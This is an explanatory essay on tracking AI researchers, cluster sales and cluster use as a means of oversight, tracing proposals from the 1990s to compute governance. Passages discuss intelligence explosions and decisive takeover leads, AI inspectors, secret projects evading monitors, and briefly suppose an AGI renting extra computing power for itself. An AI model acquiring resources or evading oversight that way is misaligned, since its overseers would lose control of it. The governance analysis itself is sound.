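# Tracking AI researchers, computing-cluster sales and cluster use as a means of oversight

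## What would be tracked, and the basic terms

Tracking, as a form of AI oversight, means trying to find out who is building advanced artificial intelligence by monitoring what goes into it. "Advanced AI" is a loose term that covers the largest current models, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that performs about as well as people, or better, across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Governments already monitor the inputs to some other dangerous technologies. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates certain ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

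Tracking is needed whatever the rules on AI turn out to be. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that if a firm ignores a law requiring safety measures when it builds one of the most capable models, the law's penalties can apply only if the authorities learn of the breach. Agreements between states have the same problem, because each party wants to be able to check that the others comply.

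Proposals for oversight would track AI researchers, purchases of large computing clusters, the work those clusters do, or some combination of the three.

A record of researchers helps an observer judge what an organisation intends to do and whether it has the skill to do it. If a dozen people who have trained large models leave their employers within a few months and join the same defence contractor, an observer can guess what the contractor plans to do and how likely it is to succeed, before it buys any chips. The observer still does not know whether the contractor will get the computers it needs.

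A record of purchases helps an overseer estimate capacity, meaning roughly the most a buyer could build with its own machines, and how fast. But the owner of many chips may have spread them over many small projects, as an employee of the AI company Anthropic, writing personally and not on the company's behalf, pointed out in a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. To learn whether the chips are all being used for one large model, an overseer has to look at activity, meaning what the cluster is computing. Activity is also the most intrusive thing to ask about, because the details of how a company trains its models are among its most valuable secrets.

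### People, algorithms, data and compute

Sastry and colleagues count three technical inputs to AI: algorithms, data and computing power, or compute. Algorithms are procedures, written as source code, that determine a model's structure and how it learns. Data are the text, images and other material the model learns from. Compute runs the algorithms on the data. The fourth input is the expertise of the people who produce the other three and make them work together.

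Researchers can make a big difference to AI progress even without more data or compute. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, came from researchers who used about as much of both as others already had, so an overseer watching only hardware would have noticed nothing unusual that year.

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. The model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the run changes them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a question. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. But popular models run in many copies, and in total inference has used more compute than training. Amazon's cloud business estimated around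 2021 that inference made up 90% of its workload. A large, busy cluster is therefore poor evidence by itself that someone is training a new model.

The line between training and inference has also become harder to draw. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes newer training methods in which a model generates its own practice material. Much of that work is inference, although its purpose is to improve the model. An inspector who saw only inference on a cluster therefore could not rule out training.

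### From chip designer to cloud customer

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, and its main buyers are data centres. A cluster is many such chips connected by fast networking so that they can work on one task. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so each chip handles a part and must keep exchanging results with the rest. Delays in that exchange slow the training.

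Several companies handle a chip before anyone trains a model on it. The first designs it. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A factory then makes the chip, usually one owned by TSMC of Taiwan, whose most advanced work depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A server maker mounts the finished chips in machines. Nvidia's own H100 server holds eight and draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 10,000 chips needs nearly 13 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. A data-centre operator installs the servers and supplies the power. The user comes last, and may own the data centre but more often rents time on it from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to its computers over the internet.

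Because of that last step, the company that buys a cluster may not be the one that uses it to build AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, lists Oracle as the owner of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI as its user. It lists SpaceXAI as the owner of a site named Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. Someone reading only the sales records would find Oracle and SpaceXAI, and would have to ask those companies who their tenants are. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, makes a similar argument about enforcing existing US policy. It concludes that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without a know-your-customer rule, which obliges a seller or cloud provider to establish who its customers are.

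### Counting operations

Two units that look alike measure different things. FLOP counts arithmetic operations ("floating-point operations") and measures a total amount of computation, as litres measure water. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. A chip or a cluster has a FLOP/s figure and a finished training run has a FLOP figure. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, connects the two with a formula that in words reads:

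total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term accounts for the fact that chips never sustain their advertised speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, so 40% is a slightly more cautious assumption.

An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that peak perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take these chips 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would take about 29 days, and with 1,000 almost eight years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Even a small cluster could eventually reach any given total,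 but below a certain size the wait makes the attempt pointless, so the size of a purchase is evidence of what the buyer could do.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers (rounded to 10¹⁵ in the example) and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation the same regardless of precision, so a developer who trains in 8 bits at the same share of peak speed reaches 10²⁶ operations in half the time on the same hardware.

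The total can also be calculated from the model's design instead of the hardware. For many large language models, the number of operations is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The data centre's operator can supply the hardware figures, while the developer knows P and D, so Erben and colleagues include a comparison of the two results among the possible checks on what a developer declares.

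Neither calculation is exact, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. Under its guidelines, the total for the most capable class of models includes the compute that a developer uses to generate private training data, even for samples it later throws away. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and research that helped only by teaching the staff something. The cluster will therefore have done more computation than the model's official figure shows, perhaps much more, so an overseer comparing an electricity bill with a declaration should expect a gap even when the developer is honest.

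### How large the largest clusters are

To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert each stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing rate. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts for the computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Stargate Abilene was second in computing capacity, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000.

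These numbers go out of date quickly. In August 2024 the record was about 80,000, and Epoch AI calculates that it has since doubled roughly every seven months. That rate is uncertain because it rests on ten observations. When the analysts varied their data within the likely errors, most results fell between a 2.3-fold and a 5.1-fold increase per year. The ranking by power also changed within November. At the start of the month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, first.

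By the same formula and assumptions as before, all of Colossus 2 would take about 47 hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, and Huawei's site would take about five weeks. Both figures are theoretical, and a data centre is not necessarily one cluster. Epoch AI names SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Still, a single large site could now perform in a weekend what would take 10,000 H100s most of a year, which leaves an overseer little time to notice such a run while it is under way.

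Outsiders can see much of this, but not all. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, so the missing compute is probably mostly at smaller ones.

### Knowing, reporting, licensing and prohibiting

A government can respond to a large cluster in several ways, which public discussion often conflates. It can learn about the cluster from satellite pictures or trade records, without asking anything of the owner. It can require the owner to report it. It can require a licence, so that the owner needs permission before buying the chips or starting a training run. Or it can prohibit the run. Tracking is how the government learns about the cluster, and a reporting duty is one way to do it. For training runs, the 2023 executive order required only reporting.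 Developers had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests, but they did not need its consent.

Sastry and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "visibility" to mean the ability to see who is developing AI and how. They treat it separately from enforcement and from allocation, which means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. Visibility can serve quite different policies. A government that knows where the compute is might give universities more of it, forecast what AI will be able to do in two years, or stop a run it considers dangerous. The Asterisk essay likewise describes chip oversight as compatible with a wide range of goals, and leaves the choice of standards to the public and the government.

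Each step also raises different objections. Critics of licensing argue that it would shut out new competitors, concentrate power, and let the largest companies capture the regulator. Little of this applies to a requirement to file a form once a year. The main problems with reporting are privacy and security. A government file on every large cluster and planned training run would be a prime target for spies.

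However, the steps are harder to separate in politics than in theory. A government that wants to ban something could use a register that an earlier government set up for forecasting, so a company that fears a ban has reason to resist the register too. Some of the safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose address this worry. They would exclude small-scale computing from the whole system and reserve controls on compute for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

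## The first proposals, from the 1990s to 2016

The debate over how to control advanced AI is older than large language models. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, writing mainly about nanotechnology, warned that automation could make countries more self-reliant and international cooperation harder. Three years later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested in *Wired* magazine that humanity might have to give up some kinds of AI research. Over the next decade and a half, a small group of lawyers, philosophers and AI theorists made more specific proposals. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys many of them.

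No text from these years appears to propose tracking researchers, cluster purchases and cluster use together. The closest is an abstract that Shulman and Armstrong posted in April 2011 for a book on the technological singularity. They wrote that checking compliance with an AI treaty would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout the territory of every member state. They did not mention sales, and they meant the monitoring more as a reason for doubt than as a plan.

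Elsewhere, the ideas appeared separately. The judge Richard Posner and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about people and their projects. Carl Shulman, who later wrote the abstract with Armstrong, considered surveillance of AI work. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote about chip factories in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). None of them specifically proposed recording cluster sales.

### Review boards

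Some proposals would have had experts examine risky research before it went ahead. In 2004, Posner, a US federal judge, suggested a law that would send scientific projects in dangerous fields to a federal board for assessing catastrophic risks. The board could forbid a project that created an undue risk to human survival. He thought dedicated work on the problem of AI could wait, and that people should gather more information in the meantime.

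In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards for AGI research, modeled on the institutional review boards that oversee medical and social science studies at universities. A board would decide whether a project counted as AGI research and, if it did, could impose anything from supervision or a funding limit to a complete ban. Safety research would be encouraged instead.

Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that went further. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it possibly the most detailed plan for regulating AGI up to that time. Under it, a body of experts would decide whether AGI or some other technology had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it. Wilson also wanted ethics organisations to oversee researchers, and he wanted some oversight of scientific publications. A body that reads every relevant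 publication could keep a current list of who is working on what, as long as the researchers keep publishing.

All of these boards would depend largely on people submitting their own plans for review. A university can require its staff to do so, because it employs them and administers their grants. A start-up has no such board overseeing it, and a team that expects a refusal has a good reason not to apply. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that developers who think the fears about AGI are overblown might follow only the letter of the law. Review boards therefore need an independent way to find people who do not apply.

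### Watching groups and individuals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, then at Oxford, observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was close. He expected this to change once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence had a substantial chance of arriving soon. The agencies would then probably start to monitor groups and individuals doing relevant research, and governments could promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. Carrigan quotes the passage at length in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*.

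Bostrom thought the difficulty of the task depended on its purpose. A government that only wants to follow the leading project can watch the few projects with the most resources, since the leader is probably one of them and missing a team of three hardly matters. A government that wants to prevent all unauthorised work has to watch far more people, because many small projects and individuals can make at least some progress, and even a team of three may break the ban.

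This reasoning assumes that progress depends on resources. If a small team could reach superintelligence through one clever idea, monitoring only the best-resourced projects would miss it. Bostrom saw part of this problem. He thought projects that need a lot of physical capital would be easier to monitor, such as whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. He thought AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper.

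The remaining option was to track people. Bostrom thought it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable individuals with a serious, long-standing interest in AGI. He was probably right in 2014, when few researchers openly said that AGI was their goal. But such a list would include few newcomers, and few of the engineers who would never call themselves AGI researchers but could still help build AGI.

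Carrigan considers the passage politically naive, partly because Bostrom assumes that technology firms are not already tied to the national security establishment. If companies and agencies work closely together, an agency may learn about a project from the company, and the government has less need to seize it.

In 2015 Sam Altman, who had not yet co-founded OpenAI, also argued in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that regulation should provide a way to observe progress. He wanted regulators to observe the companies working on superhuman AI without making them disclose their methods. He also wanted someone to look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training such a system or getting significant help from one. Looking for groups that receive help is a different kind of tracking because it starts from results. If a ten-person firm suddenly filed patents at the rate of a large laboratory,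 an observer would have grounds for suspicion without knowing anything about its staff or computers, but the system would already exist by then.

### Mass surveillance and machine inspectors

A complete ban would need the comprehensive monitoring that Bostrom described. Shulman had already considered automating it in "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", which he presented at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain in 2009. Wiretapping a whole population produces more material than human analysts can go through. Shulman suggested that narrow AI systems and early AGIs could analyse it, which might make it easier to ensure that nobody was developing more advanced AI.

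In another paper, Shulman proposed machine inspectors, because a state that admits foreign inspectors to its laboratories risks losing its secrets to them. The machine would have unlimited access to those secrets but could communicate only information about treaty violations. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on AGI themselves, discussed a network of AGIs that would monitor the world and stop any other AGI from suddenly gaining too much power.

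These ideas have a timing problem, because states need the inspector before anyone builds a dangerous AI, but the inspector is itself an advanced AI. Rivals would also have to trust it. Shulman and Armstrong described one way this might work out, in which early AI systems avoid causing a catastrophe but give some powers a decisive advantage. Those powers could then use that advantage to enforce safety rules and slow down the later steps. In that case, the winners of the race would set the rules, and monitoring would have done nothing to prevent the race.

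Privacy was another obstacle. Sotala and Yampolskiy called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and doubted that political opinion would support it for the sake of AGI alone. They thought that if governments built such a network for other reasons, it might be possible to use it against AGI risk as well. The philosopher Mark Walker argued that a system that violated privacy too much would provoke widespread sabotage. He suggested software that would edit out pictures of people and keep signs of danger, such as pictures of bombs. To Sotala and Yampolskiy, this seemed impossible to do effectively, because researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Dangerous AI work would also be hard to recognize in pictures, because someone writing a dangerous program looks like anyone else at a keyboard.

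Writers have since raised the idea mainly as a warning. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

### The possibility of a secret project

The main objection to all these plans was that overseers would have very little to observe. The law professor John McGinnis and the economist James Miller argued that AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs substantial infrastructure, but AGI research, McGinnis wrote in 2010, could take place in a garage. Miller argued that every nation might be better off if none raced to build AGI, but that most would cheat on a treaty because cheating would be so easy to hide. He thought the fear of a rival's secret progress might even lead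 a country to launch a nuclear war.

Discovering a violation late would also be worse than with nuclear weapons. Other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear agreement, but Shulman and Armstrong argued that this might be impossible after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and design ever better successors. A country that started the process a few months before its rivals could be many technological generations ahead by the time they found out, and could withstand any sanctions. The first five nuclear powers began testing bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the early leads were not enough to give one country permanent control, but a lead of a few months in AI might be. Monitoring would therefore have to detect a violation before it succeeded, which is a much higher standard than arms control usually has to meet.

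However, Shulman and Armstrong saw some value in a treaty. They thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an accident in one country's AI project could threaten everyone, including that country.

The secrecy objection rested on the view that software, not hardware, was the bottleneck in AI. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described this view as the predominant one in the AI field. Their paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set out the position of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that would need new insight and that faster chips would not solve. Since hardware would keep improving anyway, they expected there might be a glut of it by the time someone wrote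 the right program.

The numbers available then made this plausible. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that put the computing capacity of the human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the five-hundredth fastest about 10¹³. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that the two kinds of operation are not directly comparable. But if the comparison was even roughly right, some laboratories already had enough hardware for a human-level AI and lacked only the idea for how to build one, and a register of hardware cannot show who is about to have that idea.

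Sotala and Yampolskiy replied cautiously that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, and that surveillance much less elaborate than mass wiretapping might plausibly detect them. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short overview on the discussion forum LessWrong, Matthew Scherer argued in 2015 that regulation could still work because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI research. A large corporation has offices, accounts and a legal department, so a regulator knows whom to question and fine.

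Both replies were forecasts, and neither covered every case. A company's involvement in AI does not prove that a small team cannot also succeed, and an investment is only conspicuous if the team has to buy something. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that Amazon and Google already rented out vast amounts of computing power by the hour. They were thinking of an AGI that might temporarily rent more computing power for itself, but a secretive team could rent the same machines, and only the cloud company would know how much it had rented.

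### Chip factories as the point of control

Anthony Berglas agreed that software was easy to hide, so he proposed restricting hardware instead. In a paper revised between 2009 and 2012, he argued that once the field was close to AI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step, whereas developing powerful new chips requires large investments and large teams with many specialities. He proposed a ban on producing faster computers and compared it to the controls on nuclear fuel, since a bomb is relatively easy to make once someone has enough plutonium, which is very hard to get. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

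Gwern worked out a similar idea in much more detail, and has updated the essay since 2012. It concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. The argument is a chain:

1. Brain emulation requires enormous computing power.
2. Enormous computing power requires Moore's law to continue.
3. Moore's law relies on the mass production of cheap processors in ever more advanced factories, called fabs.
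4. The most advanced fabs are expensive, and they are vulnerable to states, though not to terrorists.
5. Therefore global regulation of fabs can delay brain emulation.

His target was brain emulation, which some people considered an existential risk. He expected emulation to depend mainly on hardware, and AGI programmed from scratch to depend more on mathematical insight, so slowing chip development would make AGI more likely to come first. The essay is about whether this would work, and he did not claim that anyone should do it. Slower economic growth also causes deaths, and he wrote that he could not make a solid enough case for slowing chip development.

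The first premise is hard to test because the estimates Gwern cites differ by 25 orders of magnitude. Emulation would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if a simplified model of groups of neurons is good enough, and 10⁴³ if the program has to simulate the random behaviour of single molecules. Colossus 2 has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the low estimate, yet nobody has emulated a human brain. So either the low estimate is wrong or something else is preventing emulation, such as the lack of a sufficiently detailed brain scan. If the high estimate is right, no machine will come close for a very long time, and regulating fabs would make little practical difference. The premise supports regulation only if the true figure is between the two.

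The second premise is only partly true. The largest AI data centres have grown several times as fast as Moore's law, because companies have bought many more chips as well as better ones. A rule that froze chip designs would not stop them from buying more. But every chip has to come from a fab, so a regulator who limited fabs' output as well as progress in chip design could slow both kinds of growth. Gwern argues that improvement would soon end if all research stopped, and that if research continued without fabs, the knowledge would be useless because people would have to make every chip in small, expensive batches.

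His evidence is strongest for the third premise. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998. By 2012 the estimate for one of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan was over $9.3 billion, and the company was preparing another at a projected $26 billion or more. The Manhattan Project cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars. Such costs drive companies out of the business. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old process by then, but only five could make them at 20 or 22 nanometres.

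Gwern argues that regulation would not lead chip makers to switch from a few large fabs to many small ones, because the economies of scale are far too large. Small fabs would make chips much more expensive, and the higher prices would themselves slow progress.

He also collected cases of accidental disruption. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory-chip fab in Japan dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant took two days to return to full operation, and the incident cut world output of that type of memory by 7.5% for the quarter. The factories are clearly fragile, but it is less clear how long the effects of a disruption last. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit an area that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Gwern predicted that prices would start halving every year again from their new, higher level, so that a three-terabyte drive would cost $75 in August 2013. It cost $130.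 But mergers also left only three drive makers, and weaker competition would have kept prices up even without a flood.

To support the fourth premise, Gwern cites the size of fabs. One fab used 55–65 megawatts, and a fab can contain more than 40 miles of pipes for purified water. Drug laboratories, by contrast, stay hidden because they are small and use chemistry about a century old. Electronics counterfeiters mostly use legitimate factories. He thinks terrorists could achieve little, because fabs are easy to guard against small groups and the industry would rebuild elsewhere within years. States have more lasting means, including the law.

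The history of nuclear weapons partly supports him. Most people once thought their spread was inevitable, yet 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight nuclear powers, and the newer ones had fairly crude bombs. He concluded that cutting-edge technology is easier to suppress than decades-old designs. But he pointed out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to prevent a Soviet bomb, although that danger was much clearer than the danger from AI. He was therefore almost certain that no state would ever attack fabs to delay AGI.

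The remaining option was agreement between states, which Gwern did not expect. When he wrote, the most advanced fabs were all in countries allied to the United States. But the architect of the Chinese processor Loongson expected to catch up with Intel by about 2031, and Gwern thought it very unlikely that China would join a Western plan to limit chips. The Chinese government's main task was economic growth, and it tended to regard international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. The argument's conclusion requires *global* regulation, but its premises do not address whether states would agree to it, which is the argument's weakest point.

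Gwern wanted to show how a state could slow the development of chips, not how it could find out who had them. But if only a few factories make the best chips, a state would have to count them in only a few places, and later advocates of compute governance emphasized this point.

### Funding safe AI, and defining AGI

Some of those who expected regulation to fail wanted governments to spend money instead. McGinnis argued that the government should fund projects that aimed to make AGI safe rather than try to regulate it. Kaushal and Nolan made the same case in Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They wrote that regulation works best when the government can identify the relevant actors and understand their work well enough to judge compliance. In their view, AI developers were almost indistinguishable from other technology companies and seemed to need only "computers,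 electricity, engineers and caffeine". They thought dozens of secret projects probably existed already.

Rules could even make things worse, because complying with them would slow down careful teams and let teams that evaded them pull ahead. If the first superhuman AI then came to dominate the world, it would probably have been built by a team that evaded the rules. Kaushal and Nolan concluded that public funding for safe and beneficial projects was perhaps the most promising solution, provided the rewards were large enough to attract good teams.

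Their argument depends on evasion being easy. If building a superhuman AI takes an enormous cluster, an evader has to hide the cluster too, and breaking the rules is no longer an obvious advantage. Funding is also a mild form of tracking because, as Kaushal and Nolan pointed out, it would give the government a view of technology "just over the horizon". But the government would mostly learn about the teams that applied, which are the ones it has least reason to worry about.

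In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had similarly concluded that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it would bring. The Singularity Institute therefore concentrated on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay the same as it improves itself.

A law on AGI has to define AGI, but Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that no clear line separates it from narrow AI and that attempts to draw one had failed. Better detection would not solve this problem. An inspector with complete access to a company might find a team teaching a translation program to answer questions about the texts it translates. The inspector would know exactly what the team was doing but not whether the law applied. Goertzel and Pitt also thought governments were unlikely to regulate AI over speculative long-term risks, because it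 promised obvious benefits to many industries.

They suggested that it might take an "AGI Sputnik", a technical achievement that showed the public and policy makers that AGI was possible. Even that might come too late, because full AGI could follow soon afterwards, while a new arms control treaty would take much longer to negotiate.

### How the predictions fared

The claim that AI research needs only a personal computer has held up worst. Training a frontier model now takes a very large cluster, so AI has become the kind of capital-intensive project that Bostrom thought would be easier to monitor. Sotala and Yampolskiy's guess about visible investments was right for the largest projects, since outsiders can now locate many of the sites. Scherer was also right, because the biggest known clusters belong to large companies and officials can identify the leading developers from news reports.

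McGinnis and Miller were still partly right. An important idea can come from a group that would not stand out in a hardware register, as the Transformer did. Running a stolen model also takes far less hardware than training it, so a small group can hide the equipment it needs, even if it cannot hide a frontier training run.

The Singularity Institute was right that AI needed new software, but it underestimated how much hardware the software would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first-named author of its 2010 paper, later focused his own proposals on hardware. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* describes his March 2023 article in TIME as a call for a ban on large clusters of graphics processors. Such a ban would be no easier to agree on than the treaties he had doubted in 2010, but inspectors could at least look for the clusters.

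Gwern's account of the chip industry has held up better than his intended use for it. Advanced manufacturing is still concentrated in very few companies, but he expected AI to depend less on hardware than brain emulation would, and AI is the technology that came to depend on those companies' chips. Bostrom's expectation that governments could promptly nationalise a promising project has not come true so far, and the leading American developers are still private companies.

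Lawmakers have worked around Goertzel and Pitt's problem of definition without solving it. The US executive order of 2023 applied to training runs above a certain number of operations, so nobody had to decide what counts as AGI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably the nearest thing yet to an AGI Sputnik, and the order followed within a year, faster than the two men feared. But a president can issue or revoke a reporting rule alone, and a successor did revoke this one, whereas a treaty needs the consent of rival states.

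## Why attention moved from people to computing hardware

Bostrom expected governments to watch AI researchers, partly because he thought AI research needed only a personal computer. Ten years later, the best-known oversight proposals were about chips. Measurements of how fast training runs were growing did much to shift attention to hardware, as did comparisons of how easily an outsider can track each input to AI. But an early argument for regulating hardware came from someone who thought Bostrom's fears were misplaced.

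### Benthall's reply to Bostrom

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examined Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion. In this model, a system's intelligence, I, grows at the rate

dI/dt = O ÷ R

where O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. A system that works on itself puts in more effort as it becomes more intelligent, so O = αI + β, where β is the contribution of outside researchers. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that R might rise too, for instance because the system makes the easy discoveries first. If R also rises linearly with I, the growth rate levels off, and there is no explosion.

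He then asked how large R would be for prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. He imagined a system that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the probability of a hypothesis when new data come in. The system could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. Better starting beliefs would help, but it could not choose them intelligently without data, and it would have to interact with the world to get better data. Once its algorithms were perfect, it would therefore need more hardware or more data to improve further. Benthall concluded that "regulators controlling the use of generic computing hardware and data storage" might matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms.

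This shows that a limit exists but not where it is. If a program uses its hardware a thousand times less efficiently than it could, it can improve a great deal before it needs another chip. Steady growth could also be fast enough to be dangerous.

The proposal was one sentence at the end of the paper, and it covered computers of every kind. A government that regulated generic hardware would burden every company that had a server room, and it still could not control computers abroad. To argue that hardware oversight was practical, its supporters had to show that advanced AI needs unusual amounts of hardware, and preferably an unusual kind.

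### Measuring the growth of training runs

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis better known as *AI and compute*, estimated how much computation went into training some of the best-known AI systems. Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations.

AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. If the cards ran at an assumed 33% of their peak speed, that comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations from the model's design gives a similar figure, 0.0054. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 300,000 times as much compute. Across all the systems, training compute had doubled every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over the same period.

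The cause of the growth matters for oversight. Better chips contributed, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. A developer who needs ten times as much compute next year therefore has to buy or rent many more chips, which an outsider might notice. OpenAI wrote that algorithms and data "are difficult to track, but compute is unusually quantifiable". However, its main policy recommendation was more public funding for academic AI research, and it did not suggest regulating anyone.

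The trend rested on only 15 systems, which OpenAI had picked partly because they used a lot of compute for their time. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, soon argued that experiments could not keep growing so fast without becoming unaffordable. He was right that the pace could not last. Sastry and colleagues cite a larger dataset in which training compute doubled about every 5.6 months between 2010 and March 2023. But the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers were still spending more on hardware.

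OpenAI also listed important results that needed little compute. The Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's total. Generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing realistic images, took less than 0.006, so tracking compute would have missed both.

OpenAI considered the compute used to train a single model more informative than the capacity of the biggest data centre, because for years developers could not use all their chips on one model. This is a reason to track how clusters are used as well as who owns them.

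### From measurement to oversight

Two months before OpenAI's analysis, Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described hardware as a point of control. Hwang wrote that hardware and its production are "more centralized, more able to be monitored" and less able to escape regulation than software and data. He was thinking mostly of export controls, trade policy and subsidies for domestic chip makers, and did not propose a register of chips.

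Hwang described two trends that make hardware more useful to an overseer. One was that companies were designing chips specifically for AI. Specialised chips are faster at a narrow range of tasks and worse at everything else, so a government can regulate them without regulating every computer. This largely solves the problem Benthall raised about generic hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

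The other trend was researchers using compute to replace other inputs. A program that plays against itself generates its own training data, and a robot can practise in a simulation instead of a workshop. In meta-learning, software replaces some of the human expertise needed to design a learning system. The more compute can replace data and people, the better a developer's stock of chips indicates what it could build.

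But Hwang warned that hardware might not stay so important. Researchers were working on methods that learn from very few examples or reuse knowledge from one task in another, and these might need less compute. He added that worries about access to hardware could speed up such work. Tracking could have the same effect, because a developer that wants to avoid attention has another reason to make do with fewer chips.

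*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) makes three recommendations about hardware, intended to help outsiders check what AI developers say about their own work.

The first proposal was to build security features into AI chips. Many ordinary processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that protects data and programs even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. Most specialised AI chips lacked one. In one experiment, training an image model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor increased the time per pass through the data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%. Brundage and colleagues thought such features, combined with a signed message from the hardware about its state, might one day guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip.

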